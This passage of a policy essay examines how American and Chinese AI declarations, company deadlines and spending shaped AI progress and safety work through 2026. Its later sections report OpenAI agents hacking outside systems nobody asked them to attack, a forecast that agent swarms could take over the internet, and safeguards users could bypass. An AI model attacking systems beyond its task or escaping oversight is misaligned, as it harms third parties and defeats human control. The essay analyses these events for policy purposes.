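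The administration could have included a target date for a capability in the plan. In a March 2025 submission on the plan, the AI company Anthropic said it expected extremely powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027. The administration did not turn that forecast into a promise.

Trump's Genesis Mission comes closer to Apollo. This Energy Department program aims to connect the government's supercomputers, scientific data and laboratories into one AI platform for research. Converge Digest's *The Genesis Mission* compares its scale and urgency to those of Apollo and the Manhattan Project. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), opens by declaring that America is in a "race for global technology dominance". It gave the department 270 days, until August 21, 2026, to try to show a first version of the platform working on at least one scientific problem. This counts as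 a public deadline because it set a date for a technical result, but it mostly required officials to assemble things the government already had.

The department's larger goal for Genesis is to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade. This would be a remarkable achievement if it meant what economists usually mean. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compared economic growth with the number of researchers behind it. They estimated that American research productivity halves about every 13 years. On that trend, it would fall to about 59 percent of its current level in ten years:

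2^(−10/13) ≈ 0.59

Doubling it instead would leave it about 3.4 times as high as the trend (2 ÷ 0.59).

But the department gave no measure for the goal. AI could easily double the number of papers per scientist without doubling what anyone learns from them. The goal is also due in 2035, almost seven years after Trump's term ends, so he will face no penalty for missing it. The order came with no budget of its own. That December, the department announced more than $320 million for the mission, about 1 percent of what NASA received in its ten main Apollo-era years, without adjusting for inflation.

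### A new name for AI

On September 29, 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of AI. He had asked his social media followers to choose between two names, and 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes went to "super intelligence" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). The order did not change the technology or its funding. Its only deadline gave Trump's science adviser 60 days, until November 28, to propose a legal definition (Dickey, *AI by any other name?*).

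Until Congress adopts a new definition, the old legal definition of AI applies to "super intelligence". *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, a client note from the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that this definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals people have set. A spam filter would probably qualify. This could cause trouble if a president ever promises superintelligence by a certain year, because existing systems already meet the government's definition.

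Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of four officials led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its task is to coordinate federal work so that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", according to Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* (2026). Trump did not specify its powers, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026). He also gave it no deadline.

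### The dates companies set

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced goals of building an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* (2025) reported these goals alongside plans to spend $1.4 trillion on computing power. Because a company set them, they are not public deadlines, but they are far more specific than anything in the national declarations.

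On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met the first goal. *Research acceleration* (2026) defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were running 3.1 workdays of AI agent time for every human workday, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices.

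Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and graded the result, and that most of the evidence concerns spending. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) similarly notes that the 3.1 figure measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. The figure would rise, for example, if an employee delegated a task three times because the first two attempts failed.

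OpenAI's data on success rates are more informative. Between January and July, agents generally succeeded more often at several levels of difficulty, on tasks whose outcome the company could check. But on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of the successes needed at least one human intervention, and tasks lasting days are presumably harder. A real intern also needs supervision, so it is reasonable to say that OpenAI met its goal, even though it paused a major kind of training on its newest models for two weeks that summer after a security incident.

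The 2028 goal requires much more. High-level planning is still a very small share of what OpenAI's agents do, and people choose the research priorities. An automated researcher would have to take over much of that work.

Neither goal has a baseline schedule, so nobody can tell whether announcing them made OpenAI faster. Altman called the 2026 goal only "plausible" when he set it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. The company had strong reasons to automate its own research anyway, because its staff's time is expensive and its competitors were trying to do the same. The dates may have helped attract investors or focus the staff, but better models probably explain most of the result.

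### Public and private money

The government paid for Apollo, so the program's speed depended heavily on how much Congress would spend. In AI, American companies spend far more than the government does. Three of the largest, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, now put most of their capital spending into data centers and chips.

| Year | Combined capital spending | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $113 billion | |
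| 2024 | $175 billion | 54 percent |
| 2025 | $295 billion | 69 percent |
| 2026 (forecast in February) | $490 billion to $520 billion | About 70 percent |

Federal agencies requested about $3 billion for civilian AI research in fiscal year 2025, less than 1 percent of the 2026 forecast. The comparison is rough because Amazon's figure includes warehouses and the federal figure excludes the military, but correcting for both would still leave most of the gap.

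In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created, recommended doubling civilian AI research funding every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. Congress didn't follow the recommendation.

China's government plays a larger part in AI spending. Bank of America estimated in 2025 that China's AI capital spending that year would reach up to $98 billion, with as much as $56 billion from the government and about $24 billion from large internet companies. So the state may have eventually spent more than the 2017 plan indicates, because much of its money came through separate funds and local governments.

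Private plans can also shrink. By February 2026 OpenAI was reportedly telling investors to expect it to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030, not the $1.4 trillion it had discussed the previous autumn, though the two figures cover different periods.

### Did the declarations change the pace?

In a December 2025 order, the administration credited its AI policies with "trillions of dollars of investments" (Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025)), but the timing makes this hard to believe in full. Capital spending at the three companies grew by more than half in 2024, before Trump took office. Trump announced Stargate, a $500 billion data center venture involving OpenAI, on his second day as president, but construction at its first site, in Texas, had begun the previous year.

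Technical trends show no obvious break either. The research group Epoch AI found that the computing power used to train leading models grew by a factor of four to five each year between 2010 and 2024. The growth rate was similar before and after China's plan.

Revoking President Biden's 2023 order on AI can't have saved developers much time, though supporters could argue that the American declarations sped up AI by removing rules. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. Its main requirement for AI developers was to report on their largest models and the results of safety tests, and they didn't need the government's permission to train or release anything. Spending did grow slightly faster in 2025, and confidence that Washington would not get in the way may have contributed. The simpler explanation is that the models improved and customers paid for them.

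This looks like the test reactors, where private money was already arriving and the government mostly supplied permission. But AI companies, unlike the reactor companies, could mostly start legally without that permission. Any effect the declarations had on when AI reached a particular capability was probably small, and it is too small to see in these figures.

### Where governments could matter

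Governments could still change the pace of AI by controlling things that companies can't easily buy.

**Power and permits.** A large data center can use as much electricity as a city, and a new power plant in the United States often waits years for a grid connection. In July 2025 Trump ordered faster federal permits for data centers that need more than 100 megawatts. The order helps on federal land, but states, local authorities and utilities make most of the decisions. China's government can do more because it owns the main grid companies. Its AI Plus policy calls for planning electricity, computing and data networks together. Officials later issued separate instructions on AI and energy, which CSET translated as *Promoting the High-Quality Development of “Artificial Intelligence+” Energy*.

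Government action has had its clearest effect on chips, mostly by slowing a rival. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the American ban on advanced chips was his company's problem and that money never had been. Subsidies for new chip factories work more slowly because the factories take years to build.

Government purchase guarantees helped vaccine makers expand production in 2020 before they had a product to sell, but AI companies already have customers. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The full $800 million would be less than 1 percent of what Alphabet spent on capital projects that year. Government orders could matter more for uses with few private buyers, such as defense.

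Governments hold records that companies can't easily recreate, including weather observations, health records and decades of laboratory results. The Genesis order gave the Energy Department 120 days to catalog datasets suitable for AI research, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Signs Order Launching 'Project Genesis' to Accelerate AI Science and Research*. This may be the most useful deadline in any of the American declarations. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, on about 170,000 structures from the Protein Data Bank. Governments had helped fund that database for nearly fifty years, and no leader had promised to solve protein folding by a set date.

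## How AI declarations affect competition and safety work

The declarations probably did little to change how fast AI improves. They may have more effect on what rivals fear and on which safety rules survive. Most of the evidence on both effects comes from what officials and executives said at the time, and they may not have given their real reasons. For example, a politician who dislikes a rule because it costs companies money may find it easier to say that the rule helps China.

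### China's 2030 goal in American arguments

In November 2017, less than four months after China published its AI plan, Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, told a Washington audience that China would catch up by 2020, pull ahead by 2025 and dominate the AI industry by 2030. He stressed that the Chinese government had said so. The plan's goal for 2025, however, was only to lead in some AI technologies.

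Schmidt later chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which warned in its 2021 report that China could overtake the United States within a decade. Congress did not adopt the commission's funding proposal, so the 2030 goal raised alarm but led to little funding.

China's published AI target also helped American officials justify restricting its access to technology. When the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips in October 2022, Thea Kendler, the official in charge of export rules, said that China sought to become a world leader in AI by 2030 and was using its computing power for surveillance and military modernization. American officials had also quoted Made in China 2025, though the military argument for the chip restrictions was probably strong enough without the AI target.

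Chinese products have since given American politicians a stronger reason to compete than Chinese plans did. Trump's first executive order on AI leadership came 19 months after the 2017 plan. He called DeepSeek's reasoning model a wake-up call just a week after its release in January 2025, on the day Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value. By September 2026, Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson were talking about keeping America's lead, and neither mentioned 2030 in the remarks quoted in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026).

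### How Beijing answered

Chinese leaders have mostly answered American talk of winning by presenting China as the cooperative side. On July 26, 2025, three days after the White House published its AI Action Plan, Premier Li Qiang told a conference in Shanghai that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and he proposed a world organization for AI cooperation. The conference is annual, so the timing was partly coincidence. When Trump signed an order on AI testing in June 2026, the state broadcaster CGTN (2026) quoted an American safety advocate who wanted Washington to have the power to block dangerous models.

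There is no visible sign that China responded with a crash program. It kept its 2030 goal, and its AI Plus policy, issued a month after the American plan, was about adoption. Xi did tell the Politburo in April 2025 to make the country self-reliant in AI chips and software, but the chip controls, then in their third year, explain that better than a slogan does. Moscow likewise responded more to American rockets than to Kennedy's speech. Public statements are not enough to establish what Chinese leaders concluded in private, because a government that felt threatened might still want to look calm.

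### Pressure that needs no declaration

AI companies react to one another much faster than governments do. Google and OpenAI both responded to competitors without any government having set them a goal. Google declared an internal "code red" within weeks of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, and the chatbot it introduced the following February made a factual error in its first advertisement. Within days of DeepSeek's release, Sam Altman said that OpenAI would bring forward some of its own releases.

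This pressure also affects safety work. In 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of its GPT-4o model into one week to meet a May launch date. OpenAI admitted that the launch was stressful but said it had not cut corners. In September 2026 The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (cited in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

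Investors add to the pressure. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) describes a handful of companies racing for market share and investors' money, and considers this likely to lead to the worst outcomes. Anthropic's leaked prospectus, as Basu describes it, laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning investors that the technology could pose existential risks. But a company can resist its investors to some extent. Altman postponed OpenAI's stock market listing until the company could "make confident safety decisions", though OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in private funding at the time.

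Company leaders give both commercial and national reasons for going fast. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, blamed commercial incentives for "a race to the bottom". He had earlier called the trillions of dollars at stake a trap, according to Quartz. Yet he also thinks democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies, Semafor reports. He repeated this view in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which rejects a halt partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He would presumably believe that whatever the White House called its plans. Most of the pressure to go fast would remain even if every government withdrew its declarations.

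### The reasons people gave for dropping safeguards

Trump's December 2025 order on state AI laws is the clearest use of race language against a safeguard. He wrote that the United States was in a race with adversaries for supremacy and that its companies could win only if free of cumbersome regulation. The order created a task force to challenge state laws in court and tied some federal money, including broadband grants, to states' compliance with a national framework, according to AGORA's *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*.

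Trump also gave reasons unrelated to China. Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on National AI Policy Framework* (2025) lists the burden on companies and ideological bias among his complaints, and he singled out a Colorado law against discrimination by algorithms. Companies dislike following fifty sets of rules whether or not they have a foreign rival. Republicans had tried to suspend state AI laws that summer, and the Senate rejected the proposal by 99 votes to 1. Supporters would very likely have tried again even without a race, but the race made the suspension easier to defend.

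Anthropic weakened its own safeguard for different reasons. In February 2026, it removed its unilateral promise, in place since 2023, to stop training more powerful models if its protections fell behind. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that it made little sense for Anthropic to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead. Anthropic argued in its new policy that if careful developers paused and others didn't, the least careful would set the pace.

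Kaplan's competitors were other AI companies, so the pressure was mainly commercial, though national declarations may have contributed indirectly. Anthropic also complained that governments had turned toward competitiveness and made little progress on safety, which meant that no law was likely to bind its rivals soon. The company did promise to delay development if it judged both that it led the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. This roughly matches the leader's behavior in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, where a wider lead allows more caution.

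### The slowdown Trump refused

On September 12, 2026, Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Nobody was hurt, but he feared that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months.

Amodei proposed three steps:

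1. Each leading company lets outside evaluators work inside it, with almost the same access as employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

He argued that even an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger, because current models are capable enough for researchers to learn from them what goes wrong. He said pausing in 2023 would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Anthropic took the first step immediately. Altman said OpenAI would follow, and Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis supported the general idea.

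Trump rejected the slowdown the next day, telling reporters in Ireland that "whoever wins AI wins" and that he wanted to keep America's lead over China. Johnson accepted the need for some guardrails but said losing that lead would threaten national security. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) argues that treating technological leadership as a security matter lets the administration describe any slowdown as dangerous.

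China was only one of the objections. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Trump called the warnings "a hoax" and said robots were not going to take over the world. David Sacks, the investor who has shaped much of the administration's AI policy, suspected Amodei of wanting rules that would hold back newer competitors. He also pointed out that AI companies could face huge damages if their products enabled a serious cyberattack, so their motives were not purely altruistic. A president who thinks a danger is imaginary won't give anything up to reduce it, even if his country has no rival. The Chinese threat therefore changed the outcome only if Trump would otherwise have taken the warnings seriously, and his remarks suggest that he wouldn't have.

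Sacks told the companies to slow down without waiting for permission. He was right that any of them could, but a company that slows alone loses ground unless the others follow. Amodei wanted an agreement to solve that problem.

### What the same government did for safety

Trump's administration has also hindered the American companies it promised to help. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department's AI testing center signed agreements with developers in May 2026 to evaluate models before release. Later that month Trump shelved an order on early government access to new models. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reported that his aides persuaded him to sign a weaker one less than two weeks afterward. Under the signed order, the government would see the most advanced models 30 days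 before release, down from 90 in the first proposal. Participation was voluntary, and the White House stressed that the order created no licensing requirement.

Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Officials feared users could bypass the models' cybersecurity safeguards. They used export controls because the country had no AI safety law. Anthropic strengthened the models' security with the government's help, and both returned on July 1, after 19 days.

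A government that cared only about speed would not have done this to one of its leading companies. Race language may still explain which dangers it acted on. Officials can justify restricting a model that helps foreign hackers as a way to win, because the model could help an adversary. Slowing development looks like giving up part of the lead, and they refused to do it. If this is right, a goal of dominance favors the parts of safety policy that resemble national security, rather than removing safety from policy altogether. There are too few cases to be confident of this.

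The administration was also secretive about its testing, declining to publish the framework for early access after reviewing it with the companies in August. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling", according to Fortune (2026). The tests might still catch a dangerous model, but they can't reassure the public or a rival government if they are secret.

On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that Trump called "morally binding". It describes four layers of checks on the companies, among them evaluators from outside and independent oversight at board level, and refers vaguely to future laws. It came 17 days after Amodei's essay and adopted something close to the first step he proposed, despite Trump's earlier refusal in Ireland. Amodei called the accord "a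 start" and, according to Gulf News, said "we can win safely". The accord has no penalties, so its effect depends on what the companies let their auditors see.

### The talks with China

The two governments talked about AI despite their rivalry. During Xi's visit to Washington in September, they agreed on a hotline for AI incidents. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. China said in its account that AI should stay under human control. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, though neither government put that in a written statement.

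These talks are modest evidence against the view that race language shuts down cooperation. They produced little that either side could check, and nobody knows whether they would have gone further without the speeches. For the future, Amodei ranked possible agreements by difficulty, as ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) recounts:

- The easiest would ban a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons.
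- A harder one would require tests before release, perhaps through a global standards body.
- The hardest would set a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself.

He compared the last to Cold War treaties that capped missiles while leaving each side able to deter the other. Missiles are easier to count, though, and a treaty partner could inspect a silo without learning how to build a better rocket.

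### One company slows down

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. He said no incident had prompted the delay. The company also paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Smaller-scale research continued.

The training delay is in tension with the company's explanation in February of why it could not promise to stop alone. The company may have thought that its lead had grown, or that slowing down after a public appeal would embarrass others into following. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because so much other work continued. The delay is a small precaution, but it may be more valuable as a signal, since rivals can now see that a leading company has slowed down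 at its own expense.

### Dates for capability and dates for safety

Supporters of deadlines could reasonably ask why leaders don't set them for safety. A few dates exist.

| Event | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Agent swarm able to take over the internet | March to September 2027 | Amodei's forecast |
| Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | OpenAI's goal |
| Global framework for managing AI risks | November 2027 | Request by the UN secretary-general |
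| EU duties for high-risk AI systems | December 2027 and August 2028 | Law, after a postponement |
| American laws or regulations mentioned in the accord | None | No commitment |

If Amodei's forecast is right, the danger will arrive before any of the protections are in place. His forecast is uncertain, but OpenAI's goal is only four months after the UN date, which would leave governments almost no time to put a framework into practice. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree, who takes a full day to say hello.

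The European postponement shows that safety deadlines slip too. Duties covering AI used for things like hiring and credit were due to start in August 2026 for some systems and a year later for others. An amendment that took effect six days before the first date delayed the first group by 16 months and the second by 12. European officials wanted to ease the burden on companies, but the technical standards that companies needed were also late, so the delay was partly a problem of readiness, as with fusion and cancer. Separate European rules for developers of the most capable models began to apply in August 2025.

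On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for countries to agree within a year on a global framework backed by independent oversight. His call isn't a public deadline, because he can't commit any government to it. Countries could also claim to have met it by signing a page of principles next autumn.

A fixed date may be the wrong tool for safety checks. The drug studies found more problems with products that reviewers approved just before a deadline. A waiting period for each new model avoids some of this, because it starts only when the model exists. The 30-day access in Trump's June order works this way, and Anthropic is now waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research on improving AI. Reviewers can still run out of time in 14 or 30 days. A rule that forbids release until a model passes a test would protect people better, if people could agree on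 the test.

### What a dated superintelligence goal would add

No leader has yet promised superintelligence by a particular year. Suppose an American president promised it by the end of 2028.

To justify the promise, the president would have to say what the country would win. Chinese leaders, who already hear American talk of ruling the next century, would infer what China stood to lose, and the date would show them how long they had to respond. If they believed that the United States would gain a decisive advantage by December 2028, any sabotage would have to happen before then, so the sabotage that Hendrycks and his co-authors describe would become more tempting as the date approached.

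A president who set a public deadline would also find it harder to stop. Kennedy met resistance in Congress just for offering to pursue his moon goal jointly with the Soviets. Trump had set no deadline, so he could discuss guardrails with Xi in November without breaking a promise.

How hard it would be to stop for safety reasons depends on how many companies could meet the goal. In an invented example, five American companies each have an independent 30 percent chance of building superintelligence by the deadline, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 83 percent (1 − 0.7⁵). If one company stops, the chance falls only to 76 percent, which the president can tolerate. If all five slow down together, it might fall close to zero. The deadline would therefore put the most pressure on a coordinated slowdown, which is the kind most likely to help. The promise would be more fragile still if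 it depended on a single government project, because one safety delay could break it. Real companies copy one another, so their chances aren't independent.

A national deadline would also weaken the standing of people who can halt a project. At present a chief executive can delay a training run, and the Commerce Department has shown that it can take a model off the market. Under a deadline, either action would put the president's promise at risk. Some policy already limits the power to halt AI systems. A June 2026 memorandum told agencies to ensure that no company can disable or modify an AI system that American forces depend on without prior approval, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*. The memorandum covers systems the military already uses, and it is reasonable, since a supplier should not be able to switch off a soldier's equipment.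 But officials could extend the same argument to a project they thought national survival depended on.

The Super Intelligence Force raises the same kind of problem. One of its four leaders, Andrew Ferguson, also chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which polices how companies treat consumers. The force reports directly to the president, and its task is to keep America in the lead. Congress made the NRC independent partly to end a similar conflict.

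A declaration could also help safety work if safety were part of the goal. Kennedy promised to land a man on the Moon and return him safely, so the program would have failed if the crew had died. If a president promised superintelligence that people can reliably control, safety researchers would be working toward the goal rather than against it. That promise would be harder to verify, though, because anyone could see whether Armstrong had come home, but there is no agreed test of whether people control a system far more capable than themselves.

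### Protections that AI has and lacks

Several things protected safety in earlier programs. AI has some of them in a weaker form.

| Protection | Earlier example | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Money buys speed while full tests continue | COVID-19 vaccines | Companies have the money but no agreed test of whether a model is safe |
| A reviewer can refuse approval | Drug and nuclear regulators | Government testing is voluntary, though export controls stopped two models |
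| Outsiders can check a fixed standard | Accuracy limit for the human genome | The government has not published its framework |
| The schedule has slack | Apollo's public date | No national date, but a rival may release a model at any time |
| Work stops after an accident | Apollo 1, the space shuttle | Each company decides for itself |

The embedded evaluators are the most promising addition. They will have offices, access badges and company laptops, and they can examine how a company trains a model as well as the finished product. That matters because OpenAI's agents caused trouble before any customer had bought them, so checks just before release would come too late. Amodei says the evaluators will verify commitments, report incidents and help assess models, but he doesn't mention a power to stop work. Their position is therefore roughly that of NASA's safety panel, which can only advise.

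The weakest protection is the response to accidents. Nick Reese, a former Homeland Security official quoted by ABC News, says people tolerate AI failures but not airline crashes. One reason is that AI's failures have so far done little visible damage, and Amodei worries that this makes them easy to dismiss. Foam strikes on the space shuttle were easy to dismiss for the same reason, until one led to the loss of Columbia.
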